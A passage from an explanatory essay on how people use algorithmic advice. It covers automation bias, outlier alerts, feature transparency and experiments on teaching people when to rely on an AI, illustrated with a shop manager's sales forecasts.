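Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When a researcher inserts a mistake into a sound recommendation, three other models will often disagree with it. But if ChatGPT gets a case wrong because the case is hard or the medical literature is misleading, the other models may make the same mistake, so the traffic light would be green. The trial's signal came from models of different families, which should reduce this problem but probably can't remove it.

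Qazi and colleagues' eligibility criteria required participants to be physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a structured course of at least 10 hours on ChatGPT or a similar model. The results may not carry over to physicians without that training, who might rely on the cues more heavily or fail to understand them. An earlier trial of trained physicians in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examined whether flawed recommendations harm their diagnoses. Qazi and colleagues' registry entry lists a planned enrolment of 50, but 72 took part. Recruiting more people than planned is harmless if the decision comes before anyone looks at the results, but it is a reason to want a second trial before relying on a result whose interval comes this close to zero.

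People may also treat a numerical rating as a recommendation in its own right. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* makes this argument about software that estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote. A figure such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise and authoritative, so it may anchor a teacher's judgement before she has read the essay closely, even if she knows that such software makes mistakes. The study compares the effects of showing teachers rates of 87% and 7%. By the same reasoning, a low rating on a chatbot's sound medical recommendation could draw a physician away from it, and she would still be deferring to a machine, though to the rating instead of the chatbot.

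### Do people learn anything from the alerts?

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues describe their alerts as an educational intervention, but the cuts of 28% to 49% are gains for people who were receiving alerts, as is the physicians' 7.6 points. A person could make all of these gains by looking only at the alert, without learning anything about the features behind it.

Alerts might also teach people to recognise outliers without help, since each one labels a case as an outlier or an inlier and so serves as a worked example. After a summer of alerts, the manager might notice that the warnings always come on days above 30 degrees. She could then recognise an outlier day on her own, unless the records had since grown to include days that hot.

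To find out whether people learn from alerts, researchers would need to show them alerts for a while, remove them and keep measuring. A comparison group should make the same predictions throughout without alerts, because people may improve with practice alone. The later cases should include familiar outliers, such as another hot day, and unfamiliar ones, such as a price cut deeper than any in the records. A manager who has learned only to watch out above 30 degrees would do well on the hot day but badly on the price cut, while one who has learned to compare each case with the range of the data should do well on both.

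Such a test could also reveal harm. People who have grown used to warnings may assume that a recommendation without one is sound. If the warnings then stop, for example because the shop changes its software, these people might adjust outliers even less than people who never had any help.

How much people learn probably depends on what the alert contains. A manager who reads only "this forecast may be unreliable" has to guess the reason, but "34 degrees; the hottest day in the records was 30" lets her see the rule at work. Experiments in another field suggest that showing the basis for a warning helps, at least while the warning is there. *Trust It or Not* tested warnings on news headlines. In its second experiment, participants became better at telling fake headlines from real ones when the warning included detailed results from a machine-learning detector, and they performed best with this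 warning. They trusted it less than a warning attributed to fact-checkers, which had helped in the first experiment but not in the second, where the researchers had removed the news source from each headline. People performed best with a warning they trusted less, which is another reason not to judge alerts by how much people say they like them.

### How good does the detector have to be?

The manager wants to know whether Saturday's forecast needs a large correction. A range check on temperature shows only whether Saturday lies outside the records, though it is never wrong about that. Some algorithms extrapolate well, so the forecast for a 34-degree day turns out fine. Any detector will therefore raise some false alarms and miss some real problems, and how much this matters depends on how rare the real problems are.

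In a hypothetical set of 1,000 forecasts, 50 concern real outliers that need a large correction. The detector correctly classifies 90% of the outliers and 90% of the inliers, and puts a warning or an endorsement on every forecast.

| | Warning | Endorsement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Inliers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings (32%) are on outliers. Inliers are so common that a 10% error rate on them produces about two false warnings for each correct one. The endorsements are far more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 (0.6%) are on outliers.

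The effect on the manager's orders depends on how she responds. Suppose again that the best adjustment is 2 on every inlier and 40 on every outlier, and that without help she adjusts every forecast by 15. The table gives her total miss over the 1,000 forecasts.

| What she sees and does | Total miss |
|---|---|
| No alerts; adjusts everything by 15 | 13,600 |
| Warnings only; adjusts flagged cases by 40, the rest by 15 | 14,850 |
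| Endorsements only; adjusts endorsed cases by 2, the rest by 15 | 2,550 |
| Both; adjusts flagged cases by 40, endorsed cases by 2 | 3,800 |
| No alerts; adjusts everything by 2 | 1,900 |

With these numbers, warnings alone leave her slightly worse off than no alerts, because she makes 95 large and needless changes. Endorsements alone remove most of her error. In the experiment, by contrast, warnings helped a little more than endorsements. Both results can be right, because warnings help a lot when outliers are common and the alerts flag the right cases. When only one forecast in twenty is a real outlier, the main benefit of an alert may be to stop the manager from needlessly adjusting the other nineteen.

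The last row shows that a manager who hardly touched any forecast would beat all the others, including the one who followed both alerts. But the table counts every tub of error equally, and a shop may not. Suppose a tub of error on an outlier costs three times as much as one on an inlier, because customers remember when the ice cream ran out in a heatwave. Then the total is 4,180 for following both alerts, 5,180 for following endorsements alone and 5,700 for leaving everything alone. The break-even cost ratio is about 2.1, which is the number of false alarms per true warning (95 divided by 45).

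Improving the detector helps more than improving how people respond to a poor one. If the detector were right about 99% of inliers instead of 90%, false alarms would fall from 95 to about 10, and the total miss for someone who followed both alerts would fall from 3,800 to about 550. Detecting 99% of outliers instead of 90%, with false alarms unchanged, would reduce the total miss by only about 170. When outliers are rare, designers should therefore reduce false alarms first, unless missing an outlier would be catastrophic.

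False alarms also take time to check. Fortune (2024) reported an experiment in which people reviewed AI-generated text with possible problems highlighted. Heavy highlighting helped them find more errors and omissions but slowed them down, and a medium amount seemed to give the best balance. The manager who has to examine 140 flagged forecasts to find 45 real outliers may eventually stop examining them. She might also learn to dismiss false alarms at a glance, since she can see the case as well as the alert. If she can do that reliably, more false alarms would be acceptable.

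### When the algorithm is wrong on an endorsed case

Endorsements look very safe in the table above only because it assumes that the algorithm does well on every inlier. If the forecast were instead badly wrong on 5% of inliers, for reasons unrelated to unusual feature values, about 43 of the 855 endorsed inliers would have bad forecasts. A detector that looks for unusual cases could not find these. Together with the 5 missed outliers, the manager ought to change 48 endorsed forecasts.

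An endorsement on a bad forecast could do more harm than no endorsement, because it gives the user a reason to stop looking for problems. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Endorsements are meant to save effort, which is sensible if the prediction is right, but people who put in less effort are less likely to notice an error. The meaningless match between partial verdicts had a similar effect on the used-car buyers.

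Radiology offers a more dramatic example of experts following bad advice from a system they trust. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

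The experiment attached no endorsements to single cases, and every reader saw the run of correct suggestions, so it does not show how much of the drop came from the trust that run built. The AI was also simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would accept. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that experience gives only partial protection, and an endorsement on one of those 12 mammograms would presumably not have helped.

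When the manager has no private information, following an endorsed forecast is still the right policy, even if it sometimes turns out badly. An endorsement becomes harmful when she does have such information, and alerts based on feature values miss these cases.

On the Saturday of the street fair, the temperature, the season and the price are all normal. The detector checks only the fields that the forecast uses, so it endorses the forecast and discourages the manager from adding the 40 lollies she should. The better the detector is at recognising ordinary feature values, the more reliably it will endorse the forecast on days like this.

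A check like the physicians' traffic light can turn red even on an ordinary case, because it draws on other models' opinions of the recommendation. But those models also have only the information that someone has given them. If a patient mentions a new symptom on the way out of the room, neither ChatGPT's recommendation nor the rating beside it will reflect that symptom.

A shop could reword its endorsement to allow for such knowledge: "similar to many past days; change this only if you know of something unusual happening locally". This would probably be better than a bare endorsement, though the manager would still have to work out whether the forecast already accounts for what she knows. She may be fairly sure that it ignores the street fair but could easily be wrong about the school holidays.

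## Does it help to teach people what the algorithm leaves out?

The manager would not have to guess about the school holidays if she had a list of what goes into the forecast. Suppose the list contains past sales, season, price, temperature and school holidays. She can see that the forecast allows for the holidays and that street fairs are missing. Giving people such a list is called feature transparency, and it takes little work. Nobody has to explain how the algorithm combines its inputs, and the shop writes the list once, whereas it has to compute an alert for every forecast.

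*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, cites work by Van Donselaar and colleagues showing that users may deviate from an algorithm's recommendations when they think it ignores relevant costs or information. They can be wrong about this, and a list of what the algorithm leaves out lets them check.

### Listing the inputs or describing the data

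Balakrishnan and colleagues tested feature transparency in their second experiment, again with demand predictions. Knowing which features the algorithm used cut prediction error by 25% and helped people deviate more selectively, even when the algorithm's inner workings stayed hidden.

A list of features might also make an algorithm seem more open, and so more trustworthy. *Training-data transparency*, which means describing the data the algorithm learned from, could do the same. The store manager might see a line such as "this forecast draws on four years of sales in 60 shops".

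That line gives her a reason to trust the forecast more, but it doesn't show her which of the things she knows the forecast leaves out. Comparing people who saw such a description with people who saw the list would therefore help show how much of the list's effect came from trust.

Trusting the algorithm more might achieve little, as the example of lollies and bread on the day of the fair shows. The algorithm recommends 100 of each, the manager's own guesses are 130 and 85, and the best answers are 140 and 102. Suppose the description of the data raises the weight she gives the algorithm from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose instead that the list of features leads her to start from the recommendation and add her estimate of the fair's effect on demand, which is 30 lollies and 5 loaves.

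| What she learns | Lollies | Loaves | Total miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (weight 0.5) | 115 | 92.5 | 34.5 |
| What data the algorithm learned from (weight 0.6) | 112 | 94 | 36 |
| Which features it uses (adds 30 and 5) | 130 | 105 | 13 |
| Best answer | 140 | 102 | 0 |

The higher weight improves her bread order by 1.5 loaves but worsens her lolly order by 3. With the list, she does well on both, even though she misjudges the fair.

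Her bread order in the third row is also one that averaging could never produce. She first thought of 85 loaves and ended at 105, on the far side of the recommendation. Greater trust could not have taken her there, because no amount of trust in a recommendation would carry someone past it. (By the usual formula the manager's weight of advice for bread is 20/15, or 1.33. An analyst who capped weights at 1 would record her as simply having obeyed the algorithm.)

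The 25% cut in prediction error in the second experiment is plausible. In the first experiment, naive advice weighting raised error by 20% to 61%, so eliminating it would cut error by about 17% to 38%. If naive weighting initially raised error by close to 61% in the second experiment too, the list removed about two thirds of the excess.

Other research has used transparency to win people over to algorithms, with less success. The special issue's editors summarise an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues with 744 workers and 754 managers, in which transparency had surprisingly little effect on preferences for hiring by algorithm. Giving managers feedback on their own hiring performance raised the share who delegated to the algorithm from 34% to 50%. These results concern people's willingness to hand over the decision, so a list of features could still help them deviate well from a recommendation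 they have seen, even if it doesn't make them more willing to delegate.

### Telling people to stop averaging

Someone who has the list of what the algorithm leaves out may still average its forecast with her own. The manager might see that the fair is missing and trust the lolly forecast less, giving it a weight of 0.2 and the bread forecast 0.9. She would order 124 lollies and 98.5 loaves, for a total miss of 19.5. This is much better than a constant weight of one half, but her misreading of past sales still affects both orders.

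In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to have them use only their private information to decide how to deviate from it. Prediction error fell by 34%.

It is less clear how much the instruction adds to the list, because the 25% and 34% reductions come from separate experiments. If both are measured against people who had no help, then for every 100 units of error the list left 75 and the instruction left 66, so the instruction removed roughly an eighth of the error that remained with the list. If the 34% is measured against people who already had the list, the two together would have halved the error, which is more than the 38% that the first experiment suggests anyone could gain by dropping the habit. The first reading therefore seems likelier, and it implies that most of the benefit comes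 from knowing the features.

A trainer could turn the principle into a routine. The experiment supports the principle and not this particular wording, which is written for the store manager:

1. Read the list of inputs before you look at any forecast.
2. For the product in front of you, write down anything you know that will affect sales and is not on the list.
3. Cross out anything that an input on the list would already reflect.
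4. If nothing is left, order what the forecast recommends, even if the number looks wrong to you.
5. If something is left, estimate how many more or fewer units you will sell because of it, compared with the same day without it.
6. Add that number to the recommendation and stop. Do not check the result against the total you would have guessed.

Steps 4 and 6 are probably the hard ones. The manager thinks 100 loaves is too many because she would have ordered 85. But the only factor she has written down is the fair, which should raise bread sales slightly. The 15-loaf difference therefore most likely comes from her misreading the sales history, and she should not adjust the order for it.

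### Why a question about the adjustment works better

Step 5 is the question that Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed asking people whose judgement feeds into an algorithm. In their models, asking it makes no difference if the forecaster is perfectly consistent. If the manager always underestimated bread in exactly the same way, an analyst with her past forecasts could subtract the error and recover what she knew about the fair. The question matters because real forecasters are erratic, and an analyst can't subtract an error that changes from week to week.

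The advantage of asking for the adjustment therefore grows with the random error people make in using public information. It shrinks with the random error they make in judging their private information, because that error affects their answer to either question. Controlled experiments with students and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers supported these predictions.

A small calculation gives a feel for the sizes. Let the effect of private information vary around zero from case to case with variance *P*, and suppose that her answer reveals this effect plus independent noise with variance *N*. The best linear estimate of the effect then leaves an error with variance

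*P* × *N* / (*P* + *N*).

If she reports only the adjustment, *N* contains her error about the private information, and if she reports a full forecast, it also contains her random error about the public information. In this example, the effect of the private information and her random error about the public information each have a standard deviation of 20.

| Her typical error in judging private information | Error left if she gives a full forecast | Error left if she gives only the adjustment |
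|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 17.5 | 16.6 |

The question helps a manager a great deal if they have worked through a dozen street fairs, but hardly at all if they have never seen one.

The same reasoning suggests amending step 6. The calculation assumes that someone discounts noisy answers, but a manager who follows the routine adds her estimate at full value. She ought to multiply it by *P* / (*P* + *N*), which is 0.8 in the first row and about 0.3 in the second. An estimate of +40 would become +32 for the experienced manager and about +12 for the novice. This is also a kind of weighting, but it applies only to what she knows about the fair and excludes her misreading of the sales history. It is unclear whether people could learn to discount their own hunches sensibly, so a trainer might settle for "if you are guessing, halve it".

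Software could do this part for the manager. The special issue's editors describe Flicker's FIND method, which corrects a manager's forecast for bias and converts it into a distribution of likely demand given what she knows. Across eight experiments, some using images or sounds as signals, FIND outperformed both people's own orders and the algorithmic benchmarks.

FIND also covers a step that the routine leaves out, which is turning a forecast into an order. The best order often differs from the best forecast, so the manager could predict the effect of the fair perfectly and still order badly. Unsold lollies go back in the freezer, so she should order somewhat more than she expects to sell, but unsold bread goes in the bin, so she may want to order less.

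### When the list is not enough

Balakrishnan and colleagues fixed the effect of the private information on demand in their experiments, so participants could rely on it being real and stable. A shop manager has no such guarantee about what she notices, and almost all of it will be missing from the algorithm's list of inputs. She might write down that customers seemed cheerful this week, or that the shop next door has repainted its front.

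Suppose she orders 20 products and the fair affects only one of them, by 40 units. If the routine also leads her to find reasons to add 10 units to each of the other 19, she adds 190 units of error, far more than the 40 she can remove by getting the affected product exactly right. A record of each reason, the size of the adjustment and the eventual sales would show her which kinds of reason justify an adjustment.

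A second difficulty is that people may treat information as private when the algorithm already infers it. Suppose the fair takes place on the same weekend every year. "Street fair" is not on the list, but "past sales" and "season" are, so the forecast may already include higher sales that weekend without any record of their cause. Say an ordinary Saturday would bring 100 sales, the fair adds 40, and the forecast already includes 30 of those, so it recommends 130. If she adds her 40, she orders 170, which is 30 too many, whereas the forecast alone would have been only 10 short.

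If the forecast already includes a share *c* of an effect of size *p*, adding the whole effect gives an error of *c* × *p*, and adding nothing gives an error of (1 − *c*) × *p*. So she should add the whole effect rather than nothing only if the forecast includes less than half of it. She can roughly estimate *c* by comparing the forecast with those for the Saturdays before and after. If it is already 30 higher and neither the weather nor the price explains the difference, it probably already accounts for the fair.

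Step 3 of the routine is meant to catch this overlap, but it may be the step people do worst. The radiologists in the abstract on Marginal Revolution neglected this kind of overlap, and it isn't clear that a list of the algorithm's inputs would fix that. If the X-ray is the only input, the patient's account of a fall is information the algorithm lacks, but the radiologist's impression of a shadow comes from the image the algorithm already has, although it may feel to her like something only she knows.

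Experience raises the same problem. In a field experiment on a ride-hailing platform, Liu and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to go to a recommended location when the recommendation clashed with their past experience of that place at that time of day. Drivers may well regard this experience as inside knowledge, but the platform presumably has records of how each location has performed at each hour, across all its drivers. It is much less likely to have information about what a driver can see on the spot, such as a theatre letting out early.

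The third difficulty is that an algorithm can misuse an input it has. In the experiments, the algorithm made optimal use of its inputs, so private information was the only good reason to deviate. On the record-hot Saturday, temperature is on the manager's list and she knows nothing else relevant, so under step 4 she orders what the forecast recommends. If the forecast is 40 tubs too low, following the routine has kept her from correcting it.

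In principle, the two kinds of teaching complement each other. A warning would alert the manager to the hot Saturday, and the list of features would show that the algorithm leaves out the street fair. A manager who had both would need an exception in step 4, so that they keep the recommendation when they have nothing to add unless there is a warning.

### Explanations of single predictions

Many systems try to help people by explaining each prediction. The manager might see that the forecast of 120 tubs starts from a base of 55 and adds 30 because it is a Saturday, 25 because the weather is warm and 10 because the price is low. This shows her where the 120 comes from but not what the forecast leaves out, which is what she needs to know on the day of the fair.

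An explanation of a forecast doesn't reliably show what the algorithm leaves out, because explanations often list only the few inputs that mattered most. If school holidays are missing from the top three, the algorithm may still use them but have given them little weight this week. A manager who assumed the forecast ignored holidays would add an allowance for them and count them twice. A complete list of inputs avoids this problem because it includes every variable, however much or little each one matters on a particular day.

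This kind of explanation also draws her attention to the public features. She may look at the 25 tubs for warm weather, think 15 sounds more reasonable and take 10 off. If the algorithm uses its inputs well, she should avoid such changes, and the explanation has made them easier to make. Or she may find the explanation convincing and follow the forecast more closely in every case, as the used-car buyers mostly did when they saw more of the AI's reasoning.

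Explanations are more likely to help when the algorithm uses its inputs badly. If the forecast for the 34-degree day showed the same +25 for weather as a day at 25 degrees, the manager could see that the algorithm had not allowed for the extra heat. In a field experiment on loan evaluations that the special issue's editors describe, Wang and colleagues varied how much information evaluators had and whether the algorithm disclosed its rationale. People and algorithm together did better than either alone in all four combinations, so the benefit did not depend on disclosure. The gain was significantly larger when evaluators noticed signs that the algorithm had contradicted itself and used them to override flawed recommendations. A list of the algorithm's inputs does not teach people to spot bad reasoning of this kind.

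## Can people learn an algorithm's weak spots from examples, rules and practice?

A list of inputs shows the manager what the forecast leaves out, and a warning flags days when the forecast may be wrong. Without either, she has to know on which kinds of day the forecast does badly. She could learn this before she starts using the system. A trainer might have her order for past days and then show her where the forecast went wrong, give her rules such as "ignore the forecast on bank holidays", or let her practise with a forecast that sometimes fails.

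The main experiments on such training date from 2008 to 2023. They used simulated algorithms or models that are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. The experiments are more useful as evidence of how people use what they are taught.

### Examples chosen for the learner

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) addresses how to choose examples when a trainer has time to show only a few. It starts from a model of what a learner takes away from each example. In this model, a person begins with some habit about when to use the AI. Each example teaches her whether to use the AI in cases like it, and how similar a new case must be for that lesson to apply. When a new case comes up, she recalls the examples that are similar enough and decides by a vote among their lessons. If there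 are none, she falls back on her habit.

Write *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) for the similarity between a new case *z* and example *zᵢ*, and let *rᵢ* be 1 if the lesson of that example is to use the AI and 0 if it is not. Example *i* counts only if the similarity exceeds a threshold *γᵢ*, which sets the reach of the lesson. Over the examples that count, she uses the AI if

Σ *rᵢ* *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) / Σ *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) > ½.

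Suppose the manager has studied a bank holiday on which the forecast failed and a sunny Saturday on which it did well. A sunny bank holiday is coming up, with a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.6 to the second, and both are similar enough to count. The weighted vote for using the forecast is 0.6 out of 1.5, or 40%, so she makes her own estimate. On a wet Tuesday in November, neither example is similar enough to count, so she does what she usually does.

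To choose the examples, the researchers need a collection of past cases with known answers. For each case they work out whether the person or the AI has the lower expected error, which gives the right lesson. A program then starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the one, together with its reach, that most reduces the errors of the modelled learner. In the strict version, an example's reach may cover only cases with the same right lesson. For that version the paper proves a guarantee:

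*L*(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) × *L*(best) + (1/*e*) × *L*(none),

where *L* is the learner's loss with the chosen examples, with the best possible set of the same size, and with no teaching. The program therefore gets at least 63% of the improvement that the best set would bring. If an untaught learner made 30 errors in 100 cases and the best nine examples would cut this to 20, the program's nine would leave at most 23.7. All of this holds for the modelled learner, and real people may draw other lessons from the same nine examples.

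The teaching itself tries to keep real people close to the model. With each example, the learner goes through four steps:

1. She answers the question herself.
2. She finds out whether she was right and whether the AI was.
3. She sees two more cases from near the edge of the region, which call for opposite decisions, and the words most typical of the region.
4. She writes a rule in her own words, such as "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers". The rule stays on her screen when she starts the real task.

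### Half the learners found the rule

Mozannar and colleagues tried this on crowd workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 11 topics, the simulated AI was either always right or always wrong. Fifty people went through nine examples in the way described. Another 50 were given examples picked by LIME, a technique that highlights the words behind a prediction. Lai, Liu and Tan had used LIME in their tutorials for *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020).

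Both taught groups then answered 15 questions. For each one, they could press a button to let the AI answer, but they couldn't see its answer first. The last 50 people had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions. The scores below measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

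| | Taught with chosen examples | Taught with LIME examples | Not taught, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they gave to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions they gave to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |

The taught group did better than the untaught group on the questions they kept, which suggests that they learned to keep those they could answer. They were much worse at choosing which questions to hand over to the AI. Handing over questions at random would have scored about 47% on those questions, because the AI was right on 7 in 15. The taught group scored 50.7%, with a margin of error of nearly five percentage points.

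The taught participants tied with the untaught group overall, which is slightly better than it looks because only the untaught group could see the AI's answers. But the experiment had no untaught group that worked without seeing those answers, so it can't show how much the teaching helped. It also had no group that worked entirely without the AI.

The researchers read the rules that people had written and found that 25 of the 50 taught workers had drawn the right lessons, against 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Others wrote rules that were too broad ("AI is good at people", when the topic was musicians) or made no sense. People with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, and people with inaccurate ones scored 53.5. Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that teaching improves performance when people learn the right lessons. That may be so, but people were not randomly assigned to write accurate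 rules, and careful people probably write better rules and also give better answers.

Even people who were shown accurate rules often failed to follow them, and they scored only 53.4 on the questions they gave to the AI.

### Rules written by software

If half of the learners cannot put the lesson into words, a trainer could do it for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) use software to do this. Their method first collects data on how people do the task alone and how they use the AI without being taught. In their study of traffic lights, 25 people supplied these data.

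Next, a program places every case in a space where similar cases lie close together, and searches for regions where people wrongly use or wrongly ignore the AI. It adds one region at a time, picking the one that would prevent the most errors. A region must not be too small or too large, and enough of its cases must call for the same action. The program labels each region "use the AI" or "ignore the AI".

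A language model, GPT-3.5, then describes each region in a sentence that separates 15 cases inside it from 5 outside. The program looks for counterexamples (a case outside the region that fits the sentence and one inside that doesn't) and prompts GPT-3.5 to revise the sentence. In the paper's illustration, this changed the description from highways at night in any weather to *uncongested* highways at night.

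Finally, the learner takes a lesson on each region. She tries one case, learns whether she and the AI were right, and then sees the region's description, the advice, a gallery of cases from the region, and how well people and the AI do there. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. Everyone, including those who got no teaching, first saw a card describing the AI, with its average accuracy and the kinds of case where it did unusually well or badly. Some groups also saw the rule for the current case on screen while deciding.

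| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Lessons on regions | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons, and the rule shown for each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Rule shown for each case, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice and feedback on regions from another method, no descriptions | 80.4% | not run |

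On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with people who had the AI but no lessons (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). No other condition differed significantly from that group.

The lessons seem to have helped people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Without lessons, people ended up 1.8 points below the AI, so their changes did more harm than good, as the used-car buyers' had. With lessons, they ended up 3.6 points above it. Following the AI more often could not have taken them past its own 79%. The paper doesn't test the 3.6-point difference, but it is about 2.4 times its standard error.

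### What did the traffic-light lessons teach?

It is hard to see how the descriptions produced this gain. The paper's diagram of the method uses the rule "Ignore AI when it's a highway during the night", but the descriptions in the lessons were much vaguer. One region covers "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions", which must describe a large part of the photographs. Most of the ten descriptions also mention traffic lights, and anyone who could tell whether a photograph contained those would not need the AI. The one region of "mostly highways at night" appears in a screenshot with the advice to *rely* on the AI.

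People may have learned more from the examples than from the descriptions. The group with practice and feedback but no descriptions reached 80.4%, 2.2 points below the group with full lessons. Mozannar and colleagues note that the practice group did not improve significantly on the untaught group, and infer that familiarity with the task cannot explain the gain from full lessons. But the 2.2 points are only slightly more than one standard error, so the experiment does not show whether full lessons beat practice and feedback alone.

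The rules themselves could not have improved accuracy much. In a simulation of a person who is right on 80% of the photographs, following ten learned rules exactly gave 82.2% accuracy.

The exam questions had clearer regions for the software to find, such as sociology or questions involving calculation. In a separate test, the researchers planted regions in each dataset to see whether the software could find them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41 on exam questions and 0.06 on traffic photographs. Yet the lessons on exam questions had no effect.

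Mozannar and colleagues attribute this result to the gap in accuracy between people (52.8%) and the AI (72.9%), and to GPT-3.5's convincing explanations. The accuracy gap alone could explain it. If the AI gets half of the maths questions right and a person would get 40%, knowing that the AI is weak at maths gives the person no reason to override it.

Showing people the rule for each case without the lessons seems to have lowered their accuracy, from 75.0% to 69.8%, although the drop could be due to chance (corrected *p* = 0.10). They also took about six seconds longer per question. One reason may be that some rules were too broad. In one screenshot, the AI correctly answers that a child is likely to inherit a tooth gap from his father, but the advice beside it is to ignore the AI because it is often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations,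 and statistics". Following a rule that broad would mean rejecting many correct answers.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is on each kind of case

A trainer who already knows where an algorithm fails can tell people directly, without using software to find the regions. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements called behaviour descriptions, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They envisage showing these in training, but in the experiment they displayed them on screen beside the relevant cases, so the method is partly training and partly a warning.

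Each of 225 crowd workers did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some with a mock AI, and some with the mock AI and the descriptions. The researchers said the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the 30 cases. It got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 2 of 5 and 1 of 5 in two groups where it usually failed. For reviews, these groups were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks.

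In the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They did not significantly beat people who had the AI without the descriptions in any task. On satellite images, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, and neither the AI nor the descriptions made a difference.

The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI in only one troublesome group. The AI confused two species of woodpecker, and people who had the AI without a description often accepted its wrong answers, although people working alone could tell the birds apart. People who also had the description were about as accurate as people without an AI. On the reviews, descriptions did not help with either troublesome group. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not what to do about it.

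Each review had only two possible verdicts, so if the AI is right 20% of the time on some kind of review, the opposite verdict is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's verdict on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the 10 troublesome ones would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. Always agreeing with the AI would have scored 73%, and participants in every condition did worse than that. People seem to treat "the AI is usually wrong here" as a reason to think for themselves, and their own judgement of fake reviews was little better than chance.

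To the researchers' surprise, much of the benefit came from the 20 ordinary cases, where the AI was nearly always right and people with descriptions relied on it more. They presumably took a missing description to mean that the AI was safe to follow, as some people do with a missing warning.

The accuracy of people given descriptions also rose during the session, by about 0.6 percentage points per case on reviews (about 18 points in total) and by about half as much on birds. Their ratings of the AI's helpfulness and of their trust in it did not differ from those of people without descriptions.

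### Practice, feedback and a strategic hint

In all of these experiments, learners had to discover something about the AI, but sometimes people need to learn where they themselves are weak. Three experiments with psychology students in Sydney focused on this. In the main task, students watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether it drifted left or right. An algorithm could advise them, and it was right 70% of the time whether the display was easy or hard. The students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and barely better than chance on hard ones, so they would do best to take the algorithm's advice only on hard displays.

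When the advice appeared automatically, students generally overruled bad advice on easy displays. On hard displays, they overruled the advice too often and scored about 60%, whereas following it every time would have given them 70%.

In the second experiment, 162 students had to ask for the advice and wait a second to get it. Some had practised only on easy displays, while others had also practised on 80 hard ones, with feedback after each answer. In the test that followed, those who had practised on hard displays asked for advice on 40% of hard displays, compared with 30% for the others. Both groups asked on 8% of easy displays. So practice on hard displays made students better at judging when to ask for advice, though not at seeing the motion. Showing students a summary of their scores after each block of trials had no overall effect.

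The third experiment gave 65 students the hard practice and a comparison of their scores with the algorithm's. Roughly half of them were also given a hint that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using the algorithm on those. The hint barely helped. Students who had it asked for advice on 56% of hard displays (47% without the hint) and 17% of easy ones (11% without it). Neither the overall increase nor the difference in the increase between hard and easy displays was statistically significant. Accuracy with the hint was 65% on hard displays (63% without it) and 92% on easy ones (95% without it). In an unplanned analysis, students with the hint passed the bonus threshold in more blocks, 4.2 out of 6 compared with 3.3, so the hint may have helped them find the strategy sooner.

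Some students who ignored the better-paying strategy said they wanted to beat the algorithm. Others may have hoped to improve with practice, and the one-second wait may also have put students off. A store manager could easily want to beat the forecast for a product she prides herself on knowing.

These students had an easier lesson to learn than the crowd workers, because they could feel that a display was hard, whereas a person can't tell from a question about flowers that an AI will get it wrong.

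### Training with failures

Human-factors researchers, who study how operators work with machines, have instead let trainees see the automation fail. In several of their experiments, students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid sounds an alarm when something breaks, diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair. Students can also check the tanks, gas flows and pressure histories themselves, but they have other tasks to do at the same time.

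The operator makes an *omission error* if she overlooks a fault because the aid raised no alarm, and a *commission error* if she follows the aid's false diagnosis and carries out the wrong repair.

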